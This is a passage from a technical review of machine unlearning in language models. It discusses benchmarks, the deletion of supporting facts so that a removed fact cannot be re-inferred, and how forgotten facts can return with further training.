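| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NPO removed much of the direct answer but little of the inverse. The reversal curse may explain this, since training against one direction of a fact may leave the other in place.

Some of the other scores are easy to misread. Mistral was already getting much of the multi-hop test wrong before unlearning, so its near-perfect scores there are less impressive than they look. Llama's score on retained facts rose from 0.728 to 0.938 under NPO. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught it new facts, so part of the score probably reflects how the model phrases its answers.

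GONE has no reference model, and its forgetting scores measure suppression. In-context unlearning, which changes the prompt but not the weights, scored a perfect 1.000 on direct questions to Llama. Llama's refusal rate was 71.5%, and its score on retained facts fell to 0.273.

The retained facts in GONE also can't help rebuild the target. Dahal and colleagues required each retained fact's answer to be more than three links from the deleted answer in the graph, and its relation to come from a different family. If a model should forget Einstein's Nobel Prize, the test may check whether it still knows his birthplace, but not whether it knows where he received the award. This makes accidental damage easier to recognise. But the model may still know the closer facts from pretraining, and the retained score doesn't show whether they survived. If the model still gives the deleted answer, nobody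 can tell whether it remembered or inferred it.

### Forgotten and retained material together

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) criticise existing benchmarks because their forget and retained sets overlap so little. In practice, a question can belong to both. For example, it is an ordinary medical question whether Botox is suitable for treating migraine, but Botox contains botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. Their benchmark, BLUR, adds such overlap to TOFU, RWKU, WMDP (a set of questions about hazardous knowledge) and a Harry Potter set. They tested three unlearning methods, two of them in two variants, on language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

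The simplest test joins a question about forgotten material and a question about retained material in one prompt, then measures how much of the original model's answer to the retained question remains after unlearning. With gradient ascent, joining the questions lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.14 on Harry Potter, from 0.25 to 0.09 on RWKU, and from 0.23 to 0.06 on WMDP. The other methods showed similar drops.

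These drops probably overstate the harm from unlearning. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's answers change when the questions are joined, and even that model might word its second answer differently, or more briefly, after answering the first. Another of their tests avoids this problem by replacing a wrong option in general multiple-choice questions with a term from the forgotten material. Accuracy held up well with gradient ascent and NPO, but fell from 61% to 50% with RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal representations of the unwanted topic.

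In BLUR, overlap means that one prompt concerns both the forget set and the retain set, not that the retained facts imply the forgotten ones. TOFU could hardly have supported a test of such implications. When Hu and colleagues collected harmless texts of varying relevance to each forget set, they left TOFU out because they found it hard to say what would be more or less relevant to wholly fictitious information.

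*DUSK* (2026) comes closer to a test of re-inference. Some facts in its documents occur in both the forget set and the retained set, while others occur only in the forget set. A reference model would still learn the shared facts, so unlearning should preserve them. The nine recent methods it tested either erased shared facts or failed to fully remove the unique ones. Shared facts are the easiest case of facts predictable from the retained text, because that text states them outright. Methods that can't preserve them seem unlikely to preserve the right amount of knowledge about facts that the retained text only makes probable.

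### How the model first learned the fact

Most benchmarks take the trained model as given, but the training text also affects how well unlearning works. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught three models the same invented facts in different forms. They then tried to remove some of the facts by gradient ascent or by subtracting a task vector, the change in weights from training a model heavily on the unwanted facts. Most experiments used 862 facts about 100 people in the invented families that include Camila and Wyatt. The main score is 0.5 if the model loses the targeted and retained facts at the same rate, and higher if it loses the targeted ones faster.

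In 44 of 48 comparisons, models trained on several paraphrases of each fact were at least as good at selective forgetting as models trained on one wording. That count overstates how consistent the advantage is, because half of the comparisons use a measure that doesn't correct for how well the models knew the facts before unlearning, and the models trained on paraphrases knew them better. On the corrected measure, they did at least as well in about four-fifths of comparisons, and the improvement was never more than 0.10.

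Training text that summarised everything about a person in one passage, as an encyclopaedia might, was a greater obstacle. With such text, most scores on the family data were close to 0.5, which means the methods destroyed other facts about as fast as the targets. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri didn't test whether losing those other facts also made the targets harder to infer. Giving each fact its own sentence within the passage raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14. Deleting every fact about particular people, instead of scattered facts, raised it by 0.02 to 0.13. TOFU always does this, so its task is easier in this respect as well.

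The same experiments show how much the wording of a test matters. A model fine-tuned on TOFU gave the answers an average probability of 0.99 in their original wording, but only 0.12 when the researchers rephrased them. Wang and colleagues' reference model, which was not trained on the deleted authors, gave the original answers a probability of 0.15. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but a low probability for a full sentence is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the fact in it.

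### What a test of re-inference would need

A benchmark for re-inference would need some facts that follow from the retained facts with certainty, some that are only likely given them, and some, like telephone numbers, that are arbitrary. It should delete single facts, so that their supporting facts stay in the retained set. Each forget set would also need a reference model retrained without it, preferably several with different random seeds, because one model may get a fact right by luck.

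Benchmarks should compare the unlearned model with the reference fact by fact. TOFU's test pools all the questions, so opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the reference outputs the correct nationality for Ana but not for Luca, while the unlearned model does the reverse. The two sets of truth ratios could then be identical, and the forget quality perfect, even though the models differ on both people. Maini and colleagues had a practical reason for pooling. An earlier competition had compared outputs point by point and needed more than 500 copies of the model. For a small model and a few hundred invented people, a handful of reference models might be enough to find large differences.

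Finally, the benchmark should score suppression and inferability separately. To measure suppression, an evaluator can ask the unlearned model for the fact in several wordings. To measure inferability, the evaluator can collect the model's answers about everything else and have a judge try to work out the missing fact from them, much as Wei and colleagues do. The invented figures below show one way to read the two scores together.

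| Deleted fact | Reference gives it | Unlearned model gives it | Judge infers it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone number | 0% | 30% | 0% | Residue |
| Nationality | 80% | 80% | 80% | Same as the reference, still inferable |
| Nationality | 80% | 5% | 80% | Suppressed, still inferable |
| Nationality | 80% | 5% | 10% | Suppressed, supporting facts damaged or deleted |

The last two models would get the same score on a benchmark that tested only for the nationality, although anyone could recover the answer by asking the third model a few more questions.

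## Removing a fact together with the facts that imply it

If a deleted fact follows from others that the model still holds, a developer can delete some of those as well. Choosing which ones is difficult because deleting too few leaves a way to infer the target, while each extra deletion removes something true from the model. Wu and colleagues treated the choice as a logic problem with an exact answer. Later researchers have tried to extend this approach to facts that are only likely, in models whose knowledge nobody has listed.

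### Closing off every derivation

The logic consists of rules such as "if B's mother is A, then A's child is B". The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything that can be derived from them by applying the rules repeatedly. Wu and colleagues count a target fact as deeply unlearned if it lies outside the closure of the facts the model still has. They call a deletion minimal if restoring any one of the deleted facts would bring the target back into the closure.

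Take ten facts about Camila's family. The target is that Camila's child is Wyatt. Three others are that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The remaining six are the birth years and jobs of all three people. Suppose that there are only two rules:

(B, mother, A) → (A, child, B)

(A, husband, C) and (B, father, C) → (A, child, B)

The "mother" fact implies the target by itself, so it must be deleted too. The "husband" and "father" facts imply the target only together, so deleting either one is enough. This gives two minimal deletions, each of three facts: the target, the "mother" fact, and either the "husband" or the "father" fact.

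Suppose that an unlearning method removes the target, the "mother" fact and Xavier's job. Wu and colleagues grade it on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal deletion that the method has removed, using whichever minimal deletion it came closest to completing. Here it is 2/3. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal deletion that survive. The method has removed one of these seven facts, so accuracy is 6/7.

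By the definition, any recall below 1 means that the target is still deducible. At a recall of 2/3, for example, anyone who knows the rules can deduce the target with certainty from the "husband" and "father" facts.

Finding a good deletion gets harder as the graph grows, because other facts can imply the supporting facts. If the model also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, another rule can restore the "husband" fact, so deleting it doesn't help unless the developer also deletes the "wife" fact. Deleting the "father" fact instead might be better, depending on what else implies it. The developer has to delete at least one fact from every derivation. With 20 derivations of two facts each, there are about a million ways to choose one fact from each. Finding the smallest set of deletions is a version of the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case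 in polynomial time.

Wu and colleagues note that computing recall exactly can be NP-hard too, so they approximate it by random search. Their program picks one fact to delete from each combination that implies the target, then does the same for every fact it has picked. It then restores any fact whose deletion was unnecessary. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal deletions for more than half of the facts in their dataset.

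Minimal deletions can differ in size. If the target follows from fact A combined with any one of five other facts, a developer can block the deduction by deleting either A or all five others. Both deletions are minimal, and a method that chose the larger would still score 1 on both recall and accuracy.

### The first tests of deep unlearning

In tests published in 2024, Wu and colleagues used EDU-RELAT, a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, along with 48 rules. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. Deleting a single fact so that the remaining facts no longer implied it could require removing more than ten facts.

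No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest. By the time its recall reached 0.8, its accuracy had fallen to 0.77, meaning it had destroyed roughly 160 other facts to remove one. Making the model fail on the target alone did much less damage. The damage fell mainly on related facts. In the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

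The methods had little chance of doing well, however, because they were given only the text of the target fact and could remove supporting facts only by accident. The experiment shows that accidental removal is a poor way to achieve deep unlearning, but it doesn't test how well a method would do if told which supporting facts to remove. Also, two of the ten printed rules for inferring a child, read literally, count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, which could require unreasonable deletions.

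### Inferences that are only probable

Outside family trees, few useful inferences are certain. Wei and colleagues replaced the rules with a judge, and the list of known facts with a graph of the facts the model still treats as true, with its confidence in each. To build the part of the graph around a target fact, they take candidate facts about the target's subject from YAGO3-10. They ask the unlearned model whether each candidate is true, offering "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as answers, and rescale its probabilities so that its confidence matches how often it is right.

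A candidate fact enters the graph if the model gives "Yes" the highest probability of the three answers and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1 bit. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If "Yes" gets 0.9 and the other two answers get 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.57 bits, so the candidate is added. An even split between "Yes" and one other answer gives exactly 1 bit. The procedure then repeats from the object of each accepted fact, up to three steps from the subject.

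The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the resulting graph with its confidence levels and scores from 0 to 5 how strongly it supports the target. Unlearning effectiveness is the proportion by which this score falls, so a target whose score drops from 5 to 2 contributes 0.6. For comparison, the researchers computed a narrower version in which the judge receives only the target and the model's confidence in it.

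The experiments tested five unlearning methods in several configurations on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 targets for each model. In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower once the judge could see the supporting facts, and in more than half of the configurations it was over 30% lower. In one of the better results for Qwen, the effectiveness of a method that combines gradient ascent on the targets with gradient descent on other facts fell from 0.702 to 0.534. For Llama, the effectiveness of one version of negative preference optimisation fell from an already low 0.181 to 0.010.

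One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of the model's answer from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, enough to remove the fact from the graph. But the model still output, with an entropy of about half a bit each, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. From these two facts, the judge concluded that the firm had probably created the building.

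That is a reasonable guess, but the facts don't imply it. An architect could be known for working with a property company without having worked on this building. The judge also had an advantage because the researchers told it which fact to look for. An outsider who didn't suspect the connection would have to pick it out from many others that the same facts might suggest. The scores therefore show how well the graph supports a claim the judge has been given, and discovering that claim would be harder.

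The judge seems to assess support much as people do. Wei and colleagues had three doctoral students score 50 of the graphs, with some facts hidden to vary the difficulty, and the students' scores correlated strongly with the judge's. When the judge scored a graph much higher than the students did, the graph often had 50 to 100 facts, and people struggled to find every connection. When the judge scored it much lower, it had typically missed a step in a longer inference.

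Facts in which the model has low confidence can also help it reconstruct a removed fact. When the researchers raised the confidence required to include a fact in the graph, measured effectiveness went up, so some of the support had come from low-confidence facts. A developer who removes only high-confidence facts may leave enough information for the model to make a good guess.

### Searching for the routes and cutting them

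Both of these studies measure whether supporting facts survive, but neither gives a method for removing them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the supporting facts in a given model, selecting some of them, and using an ordinary unlearning method to remove those along with the target.

The search starts from the target fact's subject and looks for chains of facts that lead to its object. Suppose the target is that Ron (the subject) and Ginny Weasley (the object) are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. The search prompts the model for facts about Ron and lists every person or thing mentioned in the answer. It also inspects the model's middle layers with the Jacobian lens, which translates internal vectors into words, and adds likely names that appear there but not in the answer. For each name, it asks the model whether a relation to Ron exists. If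 the model gives one, the search extends the chain and repeats the process from the new name. At the last permitted step, it checks only for a direct link to Ginny, which avoids many queries.

Many chains connect two characters without showing that they are siblings. Another language model therefore checks each chain and discards it if its facts together don't support the target. The program then uses multiple-choice questions to check whether the model under test has learned each remaining fact. The supporting facts that pass both checks form a graph, each with a confidence score.

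The last step is to choose which facts to delete. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, and the program looks for the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain from Ron to Ginny. This is the minimum cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. It is easier than the general problem that Wu and colleagues faced because the program treats every inference as a path through a graph.

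Some invented confidences show how the cut works, and how it can go wrong:

| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.70 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.80 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.95 |

Suppose the search misses the marriage between Arthur and Molly. It finds one chain through Arthur and another through Molly, and the minimum cut removes the weaker fact from each. The removed facts are that Arthur is Ron's father and that Molly is Ginny's mother, with a total weight of 1.50. But the model retains the facts that Ron's mother is Molly, that Molly is married to Arthur, and that Arthur is Ginny's father. Anyone who reads those three facts will guess that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

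If the search does find the marriage, that cut no longer works, and the cut with the lowest total weight, 1.60, removes the facts that identify Ron's two parents. Missing the marriage therefore changes which facts should be deleted, even though neither cut includes the marriage.

### What the cut achieved on recent models

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They extracted a reference graph of 4,122 facts from the seven novels. From the facts each model had learned, they chose as targets the 100 with the most supporting paths. They then compared deleting the targets alone, deleting them with the facts chosen by the cut, and deleting them with every supporting fact the search had found.

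The path score below measures how far the supporting paths in the reference graph have weakened. A path scores 1 (fully broken) if the model no longer answers correctly about one of its facts. Otherwise its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. The local score is the share of answers about other nearby facts that unlearning left unchanged. All rows use negative preference optimisation with a loss on retained data.

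| Model and deletion | Facts to forget | Path score | Local score | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before unlearning | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma, targets and cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Gemma, targets and all support | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Qwen, before unlearning | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
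| Qwen, targets and cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Qwen, targets and all support | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |

Deleting all the supporting facts badly damaged Gemma's knowledge of the surrounding story, with a local score of 0.196 compared with 0.926 for deleting only the targets. The cut raised the local score to 0.844 but achieved much less forgetting. Its path score was 0.583, better than the 0.387 from deleting only the targets but far below the 0.999 from deleting all the supporting facts. The cut worked better on Qwen, where it achieved most of the forgetting and did little damage to other knowledge.

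The path score of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions also gets a high score. Each wrong answer counts as a broken path. With two methods that lack a retained loss, Gemma's path score rose to 1.000 while its local and reasoning scores fell to zero. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, perhaps because that test ranks the given answers by probability and doesn't require the model to write one. These models had probably lost the ability to respond properly, in addition to any facts they lost.

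A path score of 0.883 also leaves more room for inference than it appears to, because one intact path is enough to recover a fact. Qwen's targets had about 32 paths each in the reference graph. If a score of 0.883 meant that 88% of those paths were broken and the rest were untouched, a typical target would still have nearly four. An average over paths is therefore the wrong measure of safety, and the number of targets with no intact path would be more useful.

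When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only set to the same 236 examples as the cut, its path score rose from 0.555 to 0.716. So about half of the cut's improvement, from 0.555 to 0.883, came from training on more examples rather than from choosing supporting facts. With all five unlearning methods they tried, the cut's path score was still higher than the enlarged set's, by 0.033 to 0.167, and the cut's local score was lower.

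The procedure worked less well as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, the path score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The weakest method's score fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the paths for the added targets. But they had ranked the targets by number of supporting paths, so the added ones also had fewer paths to begin with, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more targets from the effect of different ones. Either way, a company with thousands of deletion requests can't assume that results for the first hundred will hold for the rest.

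### Deleting training examples instead of facts

A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own documents may find it more natural to choose which documents to remove. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm that wants its model to forget a plan to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Another document values the firm's largest strategic investment of the year at about $850 million. Deleting only the document describing the plan leaves the price in the model, and a reader may be able to guess what it refers to.

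Their ideal deletion includes every training example whose removal would noticeably reduce the model's ability to recover the target. Finding these examples would require retraining the model once for each example in the data. Taken literally, the definition would also miss the supporting documents, because removing one would make little difference while the model still trains on the document that states the target outright. Even without that document, if two supporting documents were each enough to reveal the target, removing either one would make little difference because the model could still recover the target from the other.

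Their practical method avoids this difficulty because it never measures the effect of removing an example. It links examples that share names, relations, answers or meaning, or that push the model's internal representations in similar directions. It then spreads a score outwards from the documents to be forgotten, so that close neighbours score highest. It also unlearns the high-scoring neighbours, but less strongly than the original documents.

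Khan and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Medium, a small model, and measured how often indirect prompts drew out something close to the deleted answer. Their method reduced this leakage by up to 49.5 percentage points compared with unlearning only the original examples. When the task was to delete whole answers from TOFU, leakage fell by 46 points but was still 47%. It fell by only 12 to 18 points when the task was to delete part of an answer, which is closer to deleting one fact from a longer record. Because similarity guides the method, it should be better at finding paraphrases than supporting facts that have little in common with the target.

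### Why overlapping facts are hard to delete cleanly

Supporting facts are hard to delete because they are connected to many other facts. Two theoretical studies from 2026 help explain how overlap between the forget set and the retained set affects the outcome of unlearning.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) uses linear stability analysis to study what happens when a model moves slightly away from the solution it reached in training. Near that solution, each example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to the distance moved. Descent on the retained set pulls the model back, and ascent on the forget set pushes it further out. If the outward push is stronger, the movement grows and the model leaves its old solution. Otherwise, the model returns to that solution and unlearning fails.

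A simplified calculation shows the effect of overlap. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1, that descent has a weight of 0.7 and ascent a weight of 0.3, and that each has a curvature of 1 in any direction that affects its examples. In a direction that affects both sets equally, each step multiplies the model's displacement by

1 − 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.96

so less than 2% of it remains after 100 steps. In a direction that affects only the forget set, the factor is 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.03, and the displacement grows about nineteenfold over the same period. (The theorems themselves are mainly about the randomness that comes from training on small batches, which this calculation ignores.)

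Ana's telephone number should share few directions with other facts, while her nationality shares its directions with the facts about everyone else born in Porto. This is consistent with Chang and Khanna's claim that a model more easily forgets what it memorised as an isolated detail. They tested the claim by adding random noise to images, which makes a network memorise each image's peculiarities. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 for the least noisy images and 5.6 for the noisiest. These experiments used small image networks, so applying the result to facts in language models is an extrapolation.

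Their criterion has a limitation, because it counts unlearning as successful when the model leaves its old solution, wherever it goes next. A model that collapses into gibberish has left its old solution too. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, instead ask how far the unlearned model's outputs end up from those of the retrained reference. For linear regression with a single deleted example, their result for ascent combined with a retained loss comes down to

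gap = ρ k e / (1 − ρ s)

Here ρ is the weight on ascent, e is the reference's error on the deleted example, and s measures how distinctive that example is, given the retained data. The number k measures how strongly a change aimed at the deleted example affects the output we are checking. For the deleted example, k equals s.

Suppose the reference misses the deleted value by 1, s is 0.5, and k is 0.4 for a neighbouring retained example. With ρ at 1, the unlearned model misses the deleted value by 2, so its output is 1 away from the reference's, and its output for the neighbour is 0.8 away. With ρ at 1.8, these gaps grow to 9 and 7.2. The formula stops applying at ρ = 2, where the method no longer has a stable solution. A developer who raises ρ to forget one example more strongly can therefore do almost as much damage to the model's output for a neighbouring one.

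If the retained data predict the deleted value perfectly, e and the gap are both zero. The unlearned model then matches the reference exactly, so it still gives the deleted value. In this simple setting, no stable amount of ascent on the target alone can remove a perfectly predictable fact, so the developer has to delete some of the supporting data.

But the supporting facts are also related to other facts. To forget that Molly is Ginny's mother, a model has to stop inferring it from everything it has learned about Ginny's brothers, their home and their surname. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that this kind of dependence can drive ascent-based methods steadily away from the reference. A deep deletion makes the problem worse because the facts it adds are the ones closely tied to others. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can estimate the two measures of overlap before they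 start, which might at least help them predict when a planned deletion is likely to do widespread damage.

### Routes that a search can miss

Even if a model could lose the chosen facts cleanly, a deep deletion would protect the target only against inferences that someone has identified. The search by Wang and colleagues found at least one supporting path for 96% of the targets in Qwen and 93% in Gemma, but protecting a target requires finding every path to it. For Gemma, the search kept 1,376 valid paths, while a search of the reference graph kept 2,794. The reference graph is also incomplete, because two language models compiled it from the novels.

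The Jacobian lens made a large difference. Without it, the search on Gemma kept only 828 paths and covered 76% of the targets. A model can evidently contain supporting facts that don't appear in its answers about the subject, and a better tool might well find more of them.

Some facts can be inferred by elimination rather than through a chain. Each Hogwarts pupil belongs to one of four houses, so if a model retains the facts that a pupil isn't in three of them, the pupil's house can be inferred. None of the three facts identifies the house on its own, so a judge that reads one chain at a time would reject them all. Dahal and colleagues mainly test chains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* includes elimination questions, but these require the model to use the deleted fact, not to rebuild it.

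Clues that are convincing only in combination cause the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues' judge can combine them because it is given the whole graph, but the minimum cut is computed only from chains that are convincing on their own.

### What the outsider already knows

A user can supply some of the facts needed to infer a deleted one. Wei and colleagues illustrate re-inference with a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A developer could delete either remaining fact to stop the model from making the inference. But most people who ask about Mount Fuji already know that volcanic activity forms craters, so deleting that fact would damage the model without stopping them from making the inference themselves. Deleting the fact that Mount Fuji has a crater could help, but not against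 users who have seen the crater in a photograph.

In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the penalty for deleting a fact depends only on the model's confidence in it. This often gives a sensible answer, since a model tends to be more confident in general knowledge than in details about one person. Deleting Ana's birthplace would usually carry a lower penalty than deleting the fact that Porto is in Portugal. To make this reliable, a developer could give every widely known fact an infinite penalty, so that the cut never includes it. If a chain consisted entirely of such facts, no cut would exist, and the program could report that the target cannot be protected.

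The procedure can also underestimate what a person could infer, because it discards a chain if the model doesn't know one of its facts. Suppose a model knows the village where Ana was born but not which country the village is in. The procedure would discard the chain from her birthplace to her nationality, although anyone with a map could complete it. The judge in Wei and colleagues' tests has the same limitation, because it is instructed not to use outside knowledge. No developer can account for everything that outsiders might know.

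### Whether the supporting facts should go

The remaining objection is that supporting facts are usually true, harmless and useful. In the example above, the smallest safe deletion hides that Ron and Ginny are siblings by making the model forget who Ron's parents are. If Ginny were a real person who had asked for the deletion, the model would also lose accurate information about Ron and his parents, who hadn't asked for it. A method can remove a lot that people wanted to keep and still score perfectly on either published measure, because Wang and colleagues' local score leaves out the supporting facts, and accuracy, as Wu and colleagues define it, leaves out everything in the minimal deletion.

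The cut added about 1.3 supporting facts per target to the deletions, partly because a single deletion can serve several targets. The full set of discovered support added more than five per target, and some targets in EDU-RELAT required over ten deletions in total. Whether these extra deletions are acceptable depends on the reason for removing the target. If a private address puts someone in danger, also losing a handful of facts about where that person works and shops may be acceptable. The loss may be harder to justify for dangerous technical knowledge, where the supporting facts may be ordinary chemistry that students need.

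A requirement to block probable inferences also needs a limit. If most people in a dataset are Portuguese, it remains sensible to guess that Ana is too, whatever a developer deletes about her. So it would make more sense to test whether the model's remaining facts about Ana improve on that guess than to require a fixed reduction in a judge's score.

The secret acquisition is a much better candidate for deep deletion than the fact about Mount Fuji. The supporting document concerns the same deal, belongs to the company that wants the secret removed, and isn't available to outsiders. Deleting it would hurt nobody else.

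## Whether forgotten facts return with further training

Companies keep training their models on new data, such as documents or graph links, after unlearning. Even if they chose the right facts to delete, this training can bring a deleted fact back when none of the new data includes it. Researchers therefore use further training to test whether unlearning removed a fact. If the fact returns faster or more fully than the new data can explain, the weights probably still held some of it.

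### Testing facts that the new training leaves out

The crudest test is to retrain the model on the material it should have forgotten. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, did this with the language model Yi-6B. Before unlearning, it scored 78.9% on a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent, at the highest learning rate in their main comparison, lowered the score to 58.2%. One pass of ordinary training on the forget set recovered most of the loss, and across six unlearning methods, most of the retrained models scored between 76% and 79%. In longer runs with many deletion requests, some models also failed on retained material, and further training restored that performance too. Xu, Yue and colleagues explain that a small change near a model's output can sharply lower its scores while leaving its internal representations largely intact.

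But the new training data contained the answers, so even a model that had never seen those abstracts would improve by training on them. A high final score therefore doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Retained or unrelated data also helped Xu and colleagues' models recover, though more slowly, which is stronger evidence that some of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a better test, in which one trains the model after unlearning on some of the forgotten facts and asks only about the others. The tested facts must be impossible to guess from the ones in the training data. With the unlearning methods of the time, the models returned to 88% of their original accuracy. A model that once answered 70% of the questions correctly would be back at about 62%.

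That figure is for facts the models learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts taught by later fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

When facts are related, it is hard to ensure that the tested ones can't be guessed. Suppose a forget set contains 100 facts about families, in 50 inverse pairs such as "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "Wyatt's mother is Camila". If we train on a random half of the set and test the other half, the partner of any tested fact has a 50 in 99 chance of being in the training half. A model that can infer a fact from its inverse could then answer about half of the test questions without any trace of the original training, so recovering 50% of the facts would not be evidence that any trace survived unlearning.

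Keeping each pair together would solve this problem, but a husband and a father can also reveal a mother, a birthplace can suggest a nationality, and the retained set may contain other clues. Someone would have to find every such connection before splitting the facts, which is as hard as finding every supporting fact for a deep deletion.

### Subtracting what the reference regains

Instead of removing every connection, one can measure what the connections contribute. Fazel and colleagues do this with the measure of leakage described earlier, whose formula is

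leakage = (U₁ − U₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

where U₀ and U₁ are the unlearned model's scores on the deleted facts before and after further training, and R₀ and R₁ are the retrained reference's before and after the same training. Suppose the unlearned model goes from 5% to 60% on the family facts, while the reference goes from 2% to 50%. The first rise looks alarming, but 48 of the 55 points also appear in a model that never saw the facts. The leakage is 7 points.

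The idea of giving both models identical training comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*. In image classifiers, they found that accuracy on forgotten examples could rise from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on retained examples alone.

Leakage can be misleading when an edit removes too much. Suppose an unlearned graph model scores 0.10 on the deleted facts and the reference scores 0.22. After further training, both score 0.24. The leakage is the difference between their gains, 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12, even though the two models end with the same score. The edit may have damaged some supporting facts, which the further training then repaired, letting the model make the same inferences as the reference. A careful evaluator would also compare the final scores.

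In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report enough data to calculate leakage for language models on TOFU. They measured extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning. They then trained each model further, either on retained facts only or on a mixture of retained and forgotten facts. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three sizes of forget set, and the leakage calculated from those results.

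| Model | Score before | Leakage, retained facts only | Leakage, retained and forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Ascent plus retained loss | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

RMU, which disturbs a model's internal representations, had the lowest score before further training but the highest leakage on the mixture, so choosing a model by that score alone would have been a mistake.

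The reference model also makes the crude test informative. Its score rose by only about 0.02 after training on the mixture, so the training was too brief to teach a new model much. The RMU model's score rose by 0.70 on the same data, so it must have had a large head start. Subtracting the reference model's rise hardly changes these numbers, because most TOFU facts can't be inferred from one another. In a knowledge graph, where facts can be inferred from one another, the subtraction can change the result a great deal.

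### What the new training repairs

After unlearning, a model can recover a fact by training on data that doesn't contain it. Experiments on language models suggest this happens because unlearning often damages something the fact depends on, and ordinary training repairs it.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make a small language model forget ten of TOFU's authors. They then trained it on questions about the same authors, leaving out every question that mentioned one chosen book by each. One author wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked for the second title, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After training on text that mentioned only the first title, it answered correctly. They recovered more than 70% of the missing titles this way after light unlearning, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder. Nobody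 could infer one title from the other, so the recovered titles must have remained in the model after unlearning.

They ran a similar test with the Harry Potter books, in which Llama-2-7B regained the name Hermione Granger after further training on excerpts that never mentioned her. This result is harder to interpret because Llama-2-7B had already learned about the books in pretraining, so a reference model that lacked only the researchers' own fine-tuning would probably produce her name too.

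A simpler experiment shows how relearning one item can bring back another. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony". After 17 training steps, "Mark" came back in 100% of tests if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, 97% if five times, 23% if three times and 0% if once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring the first restored the second. Facts repeated often in the training text should therefore be the most likely to return.

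*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests which kind of new training text best revives a forgotten fact. The target questions gave the places and dates of birth of deleted TOFU authors and asked for their full names. One training set covered other facts about the same authors, and a second asked for the full names of different authors in questions worded the same way. The second set revived the deleted names much more readily. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, while the second restored the names within a few updates.

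This result is surprising because the text about the same authors contained the missing names, in sentences such as one stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The target question goes in the opposite direction, from birthplace to name, so the reversal curse may explain why that sentence didn't help.

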